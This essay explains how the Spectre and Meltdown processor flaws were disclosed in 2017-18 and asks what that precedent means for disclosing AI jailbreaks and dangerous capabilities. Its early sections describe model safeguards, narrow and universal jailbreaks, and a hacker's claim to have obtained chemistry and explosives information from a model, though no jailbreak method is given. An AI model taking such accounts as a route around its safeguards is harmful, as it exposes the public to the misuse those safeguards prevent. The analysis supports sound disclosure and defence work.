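# The Spectre and Meltdown embargo as a precedent for disclosing AI jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities

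## Coordinated disclosure, processor flaws and jailbreaks: the basic ideas

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws in computer processors. Together they affected almost every desktop, laptop, cloud server and smartphone in use when they became public in January 2018. Researchers had reported them privately to the chip makers about seven months earlier, and a small group of companies kept them secret while preparing fixes. Security specialists call this practice coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed.

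AI developers now face decisions that look similar. When someone finds a way to make a chatbot give help it should refuse, or discovers that a new model can do something seriously harmful, somebody has to decide whom to tell, how long to keep quiet and what to publish. Whether the handling of Spectre can guide those decisions depends on how closely the problems resemble each other.

### How coordinated disclosure works

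The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has worked on disclosure since 1988. It is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the vendors whose products contain them. CERT/CC, in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapts an international standard to describe the process:

- **Discovery.** A researcher finds the flaw.
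- **Reporting.** The researcher sends a report to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary.
- **Validation.** The vendor or coordinator checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others that are waiting.
- **Remediation.** The vendor develops and tests a fix, usually a software patch, and the person who reported the flaw confirms that it works.
- **Public awareness.** Those involved publish the flaw together with the remedy.
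- **Deployment.** The people who run the affected systems install the fix.

Some versions of the list are shorter. When Art Manion, then technical manager for vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, testified to the US Senate about Spectre, his diagram of the phases ended at public awareness. But Manion (2018), in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, told the senators that the process is over only when fixes are in wide use. Wide use matters because a published flaw is most dangerous to people who have not installed the patch.

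AI is already straining the middle of this process. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, participants described a flood of AI-assisted reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Deana O'Meara of the chip maker NVIDIA said that as vulnerabilities become easier to find, the hard part becomes validating and fixing what people find.

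CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites research at Carnegie Mellon that found neither telling everyone everything at once nor never telling anyone anything to be best for society. Immediate publication tells attackers about a flaw before anyone has a defence against it. If the flaw is never disclosed, users can't protect themselves from anyone else who finds it.

Between those extremes, vendors, finders and users want different things. Vendors want time, because complicated flaws take longer to fix and so do simple ones that affect many products. Some also dislike having a long public list of flaws, though CERT/CC considers a consistent and timely response a better sign of a vendor's security than a short list. Finders want a deadline, because many plan to present their work at a conference and because a vendor without a deadline can put off the repair indefinitely. Users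 want to know what is wrong with the products they depend on, since they may be able to limit the danger themselves. In *Disclosure Timing*, CERT/CC answers "It depends" to the question of whether 45 days is enough or 217 too many. It also warns that an embargo, the agreement to say nothing before a set date, binds only those who made it, and not an attacker who notices the same flaw.

These conflicts are manageable when there is one finder and one vendor. Manion told the senators that disclosure between two parties "is largely a solved problem", meaning that established procedures usually lead to an outcome both sides can accept. That is a little generous, since CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* lists ways in which even two parties can fail, such as ego or a finder being unable to reach the vendor.

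Manion called multi-party disclosure, where several vendors must act on the same flaw, "unsolved". Vendors develop, test and release software at different speeds. The first to finish a patch must either withhold it while its own customers stay exposed, or release it and alert attackers to the flaw in other vendors' unpatched products. A coordinator who tries to be fair will almost certainly overlook some company further down the supply chain, and each additional company told about the flaw makes a leak more likely.

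How bad this gets depends on how the supply chain is structured. In what CERT/CC calls a vertical chain, one vendor writes the fix and many others build it into their products. A flaw in a component of the Android phone system, for example, might need work from the component's developer, Google, the handset maker and the phone network in turn, and every handover makes a timely fix less likely. In a horizontal chain, many vendors have the same flaw in separate products and each must write its own fix. Such cases are rarer and harder to coordinate, and CERT/CC still counts a set of flaws from 2002 in SNMP, a network protocol, among the most complex it has handled.

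In Manion's account, Spectre and Meltdown combined both patterns, because competing chip makers had to act and so did the companies whose operating systems run on the chips. He thought the technology was less of a problem than getting organisations with different motives and timetables to act together. Multi-party disclosure is now common, though it remains an unsolved problem. So much software contains other companies' components that CERT/CC now uses the terms for two-party and multi-party disclosure interchangeably.

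### How Spectre and Meltdown worked

A processor works much faster than the main memory that supplies its data. It often reaches a branch in a program before it has the value that decides which path to take, and waiting for that value can take several hundred clock cycles. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes how modern processors use that time through speculative execution. The processor saves a checkpoint, guesses the likelier path and continues along it. If the guess is right, the work is already done. If it is wrong, the processor discards the work and returns to the checkpoint, having lost about as much time as it would have by waiting.

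However, returning to the checkpoint does not undo any changes the discarded work made to the cache, a small and very fast memory that holds recently used data. Cached data arrives faster than data from main memory, so a hostile program can time its own reads, work out what the discarded work accessed, and from that infer data it has no permission to see. Specialists call such a leak a side channel because the information escapes through a by-product of the computation (here, timing) rather than its output.

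Spectre and Meltdown use this leak to get past different barriers. Spectre makes another program do speculative work that it would never do in correct operation, which exposes that program's data. Meltdown lets an ordinary program read the operating system's memory without relying on a guess about a fork, because instructions on the affected chips could run before the check that should have stopped them. According to the discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, they verified Spectre on Intel, AMD and ARM processors but Meltdown only on Intel's, and they judged Spectre harder to exploit and to mitigate. The attacks could expose passwords and encryption keys. Manion saw the greatest risk in cloud services, where strangers run programs on the same machine.

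The vulnerabilities came from a design choice, not a programmer's mistake. Chip makers had built speculation into their processors for speed, and had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the processor reversed them. Intel relied on this distinction when the news broke on 3 January 2018, saying that the devices were "operating as designed" and that reports of a "bug" or a "flaw" were incorrect. The company had an obvious interest in that wording, which it published with the notice of a call for investors. Intel (2018) repeated in a later technical analysis that the processors were not working outside their specification.

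Intel was right on this narrow point, but that made the problem harder to fix. Correcting an ordinary programming error takes nothing useful away from anyone, whereas speculation was a feature that customers were paying for. Kocher and colleagues expected only makeshift countermeasures for existing chips and thought that sound solutions would require new processor designs. Manion likewise told the Senate that software updates could mitigate some variants (make an attack harder without removing its cause), but that most would need new hardware to resolve fully.

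### Safeguards, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities

AI developers face a similar dilemma, because the knowledge that makes a model useful to a chemist or a security engineer can also help a criminal. Most of the leading models are hosted, meaning that they run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud provider, and users send requests without having a copy of the model. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), in its updated web edition, notes that providers of hosted software can often get a fix to most customers quickly. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, has no control over the copies already released.

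Developers use several safeguards to prevent misuse of a hosted model. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look harmful. They also monitor use for signs of abuse and restrict who may use the most capable versions. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and its restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to the security site Arms Cyber. Fable 5 adds classifiers that intercept risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so it sometimes blocks harmless requests when the classifiers cannot tell that they are safe.

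A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones. It expected that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks too, and suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance. A software company can reasonably hope that a patch will fix a bug for good, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak expects more to follow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had similarly concluded that patches to earlier machine-learning systems often closed a security hole only partly, and at considerable expense or a loss of performance.

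People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had provided useful information on subjects including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Arms Cyber wrote that Fable 5's safety architecture had fallen within 48 hours. The disagreement is partly about which layer of protection has to fail. A model's refusal training can fail while the classifiers still stop the worst requests, and an observer who looks only at the first failure will call it a jailbreak. But Anthropic's test also depends on what counts as "meaningful" help, which the company judged for its own product. The industry has no agreed severity scale for resolving such disputes.

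A dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model can do something seriously harmful, whether or not its safeguards hold. A developer may make such a finding in its own laboratory before release, without a jailbreak, and a jailbreak of a weak model may yield nothing dangerous. For example, a better classifier can block a jailbreak in Fable 5 without changing the abilities of the model it shares with Mythos 5.

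Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities also differ in who needs early warning. With a jailbreak, the developer can act on the warning. If a model is found to be very good at discovering holes in other companies' software, those companies need the warning. Defenders want this ability too, so it is not simply a defect. Anthropic calls all security capabilities "dual use" and has Fable 5's classifiers block the uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware.

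### "Vulnerability" and "flaw"

Existing disclosure rules apply to vulnerabilities, so whether they cover jailbreaks depends on whether a jailbreak counts as one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker reads what should be private, alters what should stay intact or stops something from working. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and it makes no exception for products that work as designed. Spectre and Meltdown received CVE entries even though Intel objected to the word "flaw".

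Jailbreaks fit the definition of a vulnerability less well. When a model explains something it should have refused to explain, no files have leaked and the service is still running. One could argue that the jailbreak violates a security policy, in the form of the developer's usage rules. However, the cataloguing rules advise that getting round an "inherently imperfect" detection technique is generally not a vulnerability, and a safety classifier looks very much like such a technique. Those rules also forbid the organisations that assign catalogue numbers from deciding on the type of technology alone, so AI products are not automatically exempt. OpenAI (2025), one of those organisations, settled the question for its own products by excluding jailbreaks from its policy and asking people to report them through separate channels.

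Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the wider term "flaw" for "unexpected model behavior" that falls outside the model's defined purpose and limits. They wanted a new term for two reasons. Many serious complaints about AI, such as bias against a group of people, have nothing to do with security in the usual sense. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes all the time, so a single bad output proves little. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is almost useless, while a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter may force the vendor to change how it works.

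Under this proposal, flaws are judged against the model's own documentation, where the developer states the model's purpose and limits. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. A jailbreak that got ransomware out of Fable 5 would plausibly qualify, because Anthropic has said its classifiers are intended to block such requests. The obvious weakness is that developers write the standard used to judge their own models. Cattell and colleagues would let developers exclude known problems that they have no intention or ability to fix within a year, and one of their sample exclusions is for a language model with no protections at all. They would balance this with an independent panel to hear disputes and a rule that extends the stated scope to uses that have become common.

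Even so, a developer that expects jailbreaks and documents them as a known limitation could argue that the next one is neither unexpected nor in scope. A dangerous capability fits the definition even less well if the developer intended the model to have it.

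## Who was told about Spectre and Meltdown, and when

On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm. Horn worked for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, including in other companies' products. Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes a flaw, so Spectre would have become public on 30 August. Horn found Meltdown three weeks after the first report and reported it to Intel too, according to the timeline in Daniel Gruss's *Transient Execution Attacks* (2018). Gruss belonged to a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria that later found Meltdown independently.

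The chip makers assumed that Horn had told the right people at Google, although his report said that the company did not yet know about the flaws. Google's incident-response team therefore heard nothing until mid-July, 45 days after the report. Matt Linton, a member of that team, described the mix-up at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018, and SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) covers the session. Arm told some of its own customers within 10 days, as its chief marketing officer, Joyce Kim, later said in testimony reported in Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

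On 7 August Project Zero granted an extension, which its issue tracker lists only as a "deadline grace". Paul Turner, a Google engineer who worked on the fixes, said in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast's *CPU Vulnerability Security with Matt Linton and Paul Turner* that the extension was granted because users needed patches from companies all along the supply chain, and those companies could not deploy them in 90 days. Project Zero eventually settled on 9 January 2018 as the new deadline, after consulting the companies developing mitigations.

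Project Zero controlled the disclosure date but not who was told beforehand. Linton said that the chip makers "owned the embargo" and decided whom to inform. He thought they mostly chose well, though he pressed them to include others. No single organisation was responsible for both how long the embargo lasted and how many people knew, which made it easier for each company to treat an omission as someone else's responsibility.

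Work went slowly at first. Robinson said that chip makers seldom talk to each other and don't like sharing information, and for months the other companies mostly dealt with each chip maker separately. The effort didn't include web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the group that it had built a working attack against them. That was a serious gap, because a malicious web page can run code on a visitor's computer.

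Linux developers began hearing about the flaws at about the same time. Linux is an open-source operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, and its kernel (the core that controls the hardware) needed major changes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, said in a talk that he and some colleagues first heard rumours on 25 October, and only because another large operating-system vendor had pushed Intel to talk to them (covered in Kerner 2018, *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response*). Inside Google, Kees Cook was trying to get the kernel's maintainers informed before a developers' summit that month, but needed approval for each person and found the process "somewhat difficult".

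In early November the chip makers, the researchers and a few affected vendors met face to face. Linton said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another". At the meeting, Turner explained Retpoline to Microsoft and the others. Retpoline is Google's method of restructuring a program so that an attacker can no longer control the processor's predictions about which code to run next. Doerr, who asked the Black Hat audience "Who shares mitigations with competitors?", called the meeting a turning point.

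Red Hat received official word only at the end of November, after that meeting. Intel told computer makers about one of the Spectre variants on 29 November, under a non-disclosure agreement, according to a confidential company memo described in SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures* (2018). Kroah-Hartman complained that Intel then kept Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical, three companies that distribute Linux, from talking to each other. They normally work on kernel flaws together, but this time they wrote different fixes for the same problem until Intel let them cooperate in the last week of December.

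### How the secret came out

The companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January 2018, 216 days after the first report and six days before the planned date. Outsiders seem to have worked out most of the details from the patches, although Intel blamed a leak for the early disclosure.

In May 2017, before anyone at Graz knew of Meltdown, Gruss's team had posted a Linux patch called KAISER. It moved the kernel's memory out of the reach of ordinary programs, to stop attacks that reveal where the kernel keeps things in memory. By luck, it also blocked Meltdown. Linux developers write and discuss their code in public, so from the end of October the insiders presented their defence against Meltdown as a fix for the lesser problem. *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017) still described the work that way on 20 December.

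The cover story was weak because the patch slowed computers down, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, usually fights changes that do that but let these through. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports on a January 2018 conference panel where Cook recalled people's reaction: "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong". Microsoft was also sending similar changes to its Windows testers in November and December, and somebody had redacted the comments in the Linux code.

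According to the Daily Herald, the Graz researchers noticed the sudden interest in their patch, and it helped change their minds about an attack they had thought unlikely to work. They found Meltdown on 3 December and reported it to Intel the next day.

On 27 December, an AMD engineer wrote to the public Linux mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the patch because they do not allow "speculative references" to protected memory. This largely revealed where to look for the flaw in Intel's chips. Jake Williams, a security consultant and former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that AMD "basically drew a roadmap to the vulnerabilities", according to SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*. On 1 January, a software developer's blog post, python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018),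 concluded that the processors themselves had an embargoed flaw.

The next day the technology site The Register put these clues together in *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018). Its reporters lacked the details and said they were speculating, but they came close to describing Meltdown's mechanism, including the late permission check.

After that the embargo lasted about a day. Gruss gives the times for 3 January. At 08:32 a programmer announced on Twitter that he could extract a secret bit through speculative execution, and by 09:58 he had published code. At 10:18 the Graz team warned Intel that the embargo probably would not hold. At 11:01 the programmer reported that he had read kernel memory. At 18:48, eight and a half hours after their warning, the researchers received permission to publish, and they did so at 23:27. Linton explained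 the decision on the podcast by saying that once a working attack is public, secrecy mostly hurts the users who don't yet know they need to defend themselves.

Even some insiders were not ready for the disclosure. Marty Puranik, head of the cloud host Atlantic.net, said in *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement* (Dubois, 2018) that many people were still testing their patches because they had expected another six days.

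### Who was left out

The amount of warning varied enormously:

| Who learned | When | Notice before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 216 days |
| Google's incident-response team | Mid-July | About 170 days |
| Some Linux kernel developers | 25 October (rumours) | 70 days |
| Red Hat and Intel's computer-making customers | End of November | About five weeks |
| BSD developers | Around Christmas | About 11 days |
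| US-CERT and CERT/CC | 3 January 2018 | None |

US-CERT was the part of the Department of Homeland Security that warned companies and the public about security problems. An official there said that staff had learned of the flaws from the news and "would have liked" to hear sooner. Rob Joyce, the top cybersecurity official at the White House, said that the NSA had not known either. US-CERT had to advise the country about a complicated hardware problem on the day it first heard of it. It linked to an advisory stating that only replacing the chip would fully remove the flaws, which was correct but of little use to someone running a hospital's computers that week. It later told users to install patches instead.

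Smaller cloud providers had more work to do and no time to prepare. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said soon after the news broke that their cloud customers were largely protected. "Other folks had a six-month head start," said Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Joyent, a cloud company owned by Samsung. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. Turner said that Google had not tried to gain an advantage over other companies, and Google's own 45-day wait makes that easier to believe. But small competitors were still at a disadvantage, whatever Google intended. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the January panel and edits the Linux news site LWN, worried about only the largest cloud companies receiving such warnings.

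Advance notice would have solved only some of these companies' problems. Divio, a small hosting firm where Katie McLaughlin worked, learned of the flaws when the embargo broke. Three weeks later, the operating system it depended on still lacked some of the fixes. Divio's staff coped at first by switching off functions and leaving customers' sites readable but not editable. A few days' warning would have let them plan these measures, but they could not have written the missing patches.

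Open-source projects had a similar problem. Developers of BSD, a family of free operating systems, learned of the flaws about eleven days before publication, despite having contacts at many of the vendors. Benno Rice of the FreeBSD project did not think anyone had acted out of malice. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, was angrier. According to Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*, he said that only "Tier-1 companies" had received advance information and called this "selective disclosure".

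Intel also left out Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain. Kroah-Hartman, who thinks most of the world runs either Debian or its own kernel, saw this as a natural mistake for a company used to dealing with other companies. Debian has no sales contract with Intel and no account manager to call. Vendors that build notification lists from their business contacts will tend to miss such projects, even widely used ones.

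### What the companies told Congress

On 24 January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It asked who had proposed the embargo, when the companies had told US-CERT and CERT/CC, and whether they had considered the effect on hospitals, power companies and others. SecurityWeek reported from their replies that none of the seven had told either body before publication. All seven defended the embargo as normal industry practice.

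The companies were less clear about who should have told the government. Google said it found flaws and notified vendors, who could then decide whether to inform officials. AMD had accepted Google's deadline and told nobody else. In Tom's Hardware's reading, in *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, the software companies other than Google more or less said that informing the government was up to the chip makers.

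Intel wrote that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but that the leak came first. The leak explains why Intel did not brief them in the last six days of the embargo, but not why it had told them nothing in the previous seven months. Intel's stronger argument was that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users, and that telling the operators of critical infrastructure would not have produced patches any faster. It also judged that the risk to industrial control systems was low, since most of them cannot run unfamiliar software.

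Contrary to that reasoning, a warning is also useful to people who can't write a fix. Operators have to test patches, schedule downtime and decide which machines to update first. Manion told the Senate that these updates should not be installed on safety-critical systems without significant testing.

Intel's customers included Chinese companies, and this caused the most political trouble. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that Lenovo and Alibaba had received advance notice. Fox Business also ran the story, as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Intel declined to name the companies it had briefed. Lenovo confirmed it had worked on the problem before publication and said a non-disclosure agreement protected the information. The Journal relied on an unnamed source for its claim about Alibaba, which did not say when it had learned of the flaws.

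It is well established that at least one Chinese company knew about the flaws before US-CERT did. Williams called it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government also knew before the American one, because the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and the security researchers who raised the concern said there was no evidence of misuse. OODA Loop's *China probably knew about Spectre and Meltdown bugs before the U.S* (2018) went further, claiming that the companies had likely passed the details directly to Beijing, but nobody produced evidence of that. The claims about what the Chinese government knew, and how, are inferences, though reasonable ones.

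The Senate Commerce Committee took up the matter at a hearing on 11 July 2018. Intel declined to attend, leaving Kim as the only industry witness. Senator Maggie Hassan called the delay "troubling" and wanted Congress to consider making the government's equipment suppliers notify Homeland Security promptly. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* quotes Senator Bill Nelson calling the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Nelson also thought the flaws "seem to have been patched reasonably well", and was more worried about the next case.

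### How many people should have known

The companies defended telling few people mainly by citing the risk of a leak. Doerr told the Black Hat audience he was amazed the secret had lasted six months when thousands of people across the industry were working on it. Cook also considered the embargo a relative success and blamed the trouble on the notifications. He pointed out that if the news had broken in July, users would have waited months for any fix.

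Companies also worried about treating governments fairly. A government can be both a vendor's customer and its regulator, and a company that warns the US government has to decide whether to warn the Chinese, German and Indian governments too. Intel briefed large customers and no governments, but this did not make it neutral, because it may have given an advantage to any government that was watching those customers.

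Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on the January panel, went further, arguing that states had probably learned of the flaws by monitoring the insiders' messages, so opening the work to the whole community would have produced a stronger response. He may be right about intelligence agencies, but his argument is a weaker answer to Cook's worry, since openness would also have given criminals without those resources months to build attacks while the patches were unfinished.

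Manion took a middle position. He called the process "reasonably successful" but said that the vendors had leaned too far towards preventing early disclosure. His testimony sets out three tiers of notification:

- **Initial:** the vendors whose original designs contain the flaw and who can do most to fix it. Here those were Intel, AMD and Arm.
- **Secondary:** vendors that build the affected parts into their own products, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple with their operating systems. This tier also includes original vendors whose own policies do not allow a long embargo, and a coordinator may leave telling them until shortly before publication.
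- **Tertiary:** major cloud services, the internet companies needed to distribute patches, and bodies that protect critical infrastructure. Manion thought that a case would rarely need this tier, but that Spectre and Meltdown were the kind that might.

The first tier of this scheme worked as intended on 1 June. The second was uneven, and Red Hat received official notice nearly six months after the first report. The third hardly existed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could protect their clouds early, but two of them were also operating-system vendors and all three were among Intel's most important partners. Companies that were only cloud providers received no early notice, and neither did the public bodies.

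Manion also argued that embargoes should be shorter when more parties are involved, because they are harder to coordinate. That is difficult when mitigations take months to write, as they did here, but the tiers partly solve the problem. Chip makers can start early, and a hosting company or government agency that only needs to prepare can be told much later, so the full group has to keep the secret for only a short time. The coordinator still has to guess when the last weeks have begun. Microsoft already had a programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice of disclosures, but as Manion noted, the news of Spectre and Meltdown came out six days early, so notice planned for 4 January would have come too late.

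On leaks, he offered his own organisation's record. CERT/CC normally notifies more parties than the Spectre group did. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had told, and of none by US-CERT or the related government units. The vendors had bypassed CERT/CC, so he had some stake in the point, and nobody can count leaks that go unnoticed. Still, the way this embargo ended supports him. The clues came from public patches and from an employee of one of the first three companies to know, and leaving out US-CERT had done nothing to prevent either. (Later sections return to how leaks grow with the number of insiders.)

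He was less sure about which governments to include. He suggested either a more formal network of coordinators, building on CERT/CC's ties with its counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, or an agreement between national response teams to respect embargoes, because he did not think one global coordinator could handle nearly every such case. He expected government involvement to deter some vendors, so he also raised the possibility of independent charities or businesses.

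Intel later told more Linux kernel developers about flaws before making them public. The developers received proper notice of Foreshadow, a related flaw, and worked on the fixes together before Intel and researchers disclosed it on 14 August 2018. "Intel has gotten better at this," Kroah-Hartman said two weeks later.

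## What the Spectre patches did and did not achieve

When the embargo broke, the insiders had one good fix for Meltdown and several partial ones for Spectre, which vendors divided into two variants. Variant 1 gets a program to read past the end of a list of data while the processor is still checking whether the position is valid. Variant 2 steers the processor's guess about where in its code a program will jump next. The fixes were made in different layers of the computer, each with its own suppliers.

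| Fix | What it addressed | Who shipped it | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating kernel memory from programs | Meltdown | Operating-system developers | Whoever ran the machine |
| Compiler changes, including Retpoline | Spectre, both variants | Software developers, who had to rebuild their programs | Users, by installing the new versions |
| Processor microcode | Spectre variant 2 | Chip makers, usually through computer makers | Whoever ran the machine |
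| Browser changes | Spectre attacks from web pages | Browser makers | Users, by updating the browser |
| New processors | Meltdown fully, Spectre only in part | Chip makers | Anyone willing to buy a new machine |

### How each fix works

Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every running program's memory map and rely on permission flags to keep the program out. This was fast, but Meltdown bypassed the flags. The fix, kernel page-table isolation, gives the kernel its own map, so a program has no address from which to read kernel memory. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018) explains that this slows programs down because the processor must switch maps every time they call the kernel, for example to write to a disk. Kocher and colleagues warned that this separation does not protect against Spectre.

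For variant 2, developers could rebuild their software with Retpoline, which uses "return" instructions in place of the jumps that an attacker could steer. These instructions bypass the part of the processor that predicts those jumps. Every affected program needs recompiling, which can be a serious obstacle for old or closed-source software. Variant 1 took more manual work, because developers had to find the risky places in their code and add checks that hold even during speculative execution.

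Chip makers could also alter processors already in use, to a degree, through microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip that translates a program's commands into the hardware's own operations. The new microcode gave operating systems commands for restricting the processor's predictions. A microcode patch is erased when the power goes off, so the computer's firmware or operating system has to load it again at every start, according to *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019). Microsoft's *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems* explains that the chip maker sends the patch to the company that built the computer, which then decides whether to release it. A Windows user was therefore protected against variant 2 only after installing two updates from different companies. Outsiders could not easily check the chip maker's part,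 since microcode is proprietary and, as *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) notes, little public information exists about how it works.

Browsers needed their own changes. Firefox, for example, inserts a check before each access to a list and changes any out-of-range position to zero. Behrens (2022) describes and measures this technique in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) reports on attempts to protect a working browser engine and concludes that the leaks may affect every processor that speculates, no matter how coarse the attacker's timer is.

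New hardware fixed Meltdown. Behrens compared eight Intel and AMD processors designed between 2014 and 2021, and only the two oldest Intel models needed the separate kernel map. But all eight, including those released years after the disclosure, still needed software protection against Spectre variant 1. Hardware support for variant 2 had improved but still relied on help from the operating system.

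### What was ready, and what broke

On 9 January 2018, the day originally planned for disclosure, Microsoft had patches available for 41 of the 45 editions of Windows it supported. It had also updated every server in Azure, its cloud service, which isolated customers from each other without any action on their part. Customers who ran untrusted code inside their own rented machines still had to take additional steps.

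A volunteer list on GitHub, *Summary of the patch status for Meltdown / Spectre*, shows that patching was uneven in the first weeks. The Linux distributions Debian and CoreOS had fixed Meltdown but listed Spectre as work in progress. Xen, which divides one physical server among several customers, had no patches yet. Apple had fixed Meltdown in the newest version of macOS, but as of 7 January the two previous versions had no fix. Ubuntu's first updates broke some machines.

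Intel had as much notice as anyone, but its microcode still failed. By 13 January it had warned VMware, which makes software for running virtual machines, that updates for certain chips were faulty, and VMware withdrew its own patches. Red Hat had stopped distributing the microcode by 17 January because some systems would not start. Intel did not tell customers in general to stop installing it until 22 January, as Reuters' *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018) reports. The patches were making computers restart unexpectedly. Because this instability could destroy data, Microsoft then issued an emergency update solely to switch off the variant 2 fix, which meant that people who had patched promptly had to undo part of the work.

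Some AMD machines would not start after Microsoft's Windows update. Microsoft paused the updates for the affected models and said that some AMD chipsets did not match the documentation AMD had supplied, according to Fortune (2018). The two companies later fixed the problem, and Microsoft's *Windows operating system security update for AMD-based devices* announced that updates had resumed.

Antivirus software caused a slower problem. Some products accessed kernel memory in ways Windows had never supported, and with the new patch installed this could crash the computer and leave it unable to restart. Microsoft therefore offered the update only to machines where the antivirus maker had set a marker in the Windows registry, the system's settings database, to confirm that its product was compatible. Windows 7 came without antivirus software by default, so on many of those machines the owner had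 to set the marker by hand. Without it, an older machine also missed every later security update, including those unrelated to Spectre. Microsoft (2018) dropped the requirement for Windows 10 on 13 March and for Windows 7 and 8.1 on 10 April.

The worst mistake was also in Windows 7, where the January patch for Meltdown set one permission bit wrongly on 64-bit systems. *Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 x64 fail to protect kernel* (Dormann, 2018) reports that any program could then read all of the system's memory and also write to it, which Meltdown had never allowed. Ulf Frisk, the researcher who reported the hole in late March, found that an attacker could use ordinary reads and writes instead of inferring data from cache timing. Code to exploit the hole was soon public. Microsoft's first March patch did not close it completely, according to CyberScoop, so the company released another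 on 29 March. For about twelve weeks, Windows 7 users who had installed the January patch were easier to attack than those who had not.

Manion listed other problems with the patches for the Senate, including Lenovo machines running SUSE that could stop working and a remote-access program that would not connect. He blamed the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, a lack of lead time. Lack of time is a fair explanation for companies that heard late, but a poor one for Intel and Microsoft, which had months. Their patches more likely had problems because secret testing covers only a small part of the wide variety of machines and software that people use, though neither company has said so.

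### What the fixes cost, and who installed them

The slowdown from the patches depended heavily on what a computer was doing. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) reports January 2018 tests of scientific programs on a supercomputer before and after patching. Programs running on one machine slowed by 2–3% and those spread over several machines by 5–11%, although a few functions slowed by as much as 74%.

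Prout and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, measured larger slowdowns, partly because they chose some tests to show the worst case. Writing to a local disk one byte at a time became about 50% slower, and opening network connections took 15–21% longer. Two heavy computing tasks, one of them training a small neural network, slowed by 16% and 21%, which was surprising because such work seldom calls on the kernel. Most of the slowdown remained when the team switched off all the software fixes and left only the new microcode, so the microcode was the main cause. An isolated laboratory that cared more about speed than about Spectre could not easily avoid this slowdown if it needed the same firmware update for another reason.

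Ordinary users noticed less. Microsoft expected single-digit percentage slowdowns on PCs made in 2016 or later, which most people would not notice, but thought that most users of Windows 7 or 8 on older machines would. Cloud customers sometimes discovered the effects through their own monitoring. In *The Meltdown/Spectre saga* (2018), Stephen Kappel and John Matson of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describe how a group of its database servers suddenly began working much harder on 3 January for no clear reason. Datadog had to add capacity, and only afterwards connected the jump with the patches.

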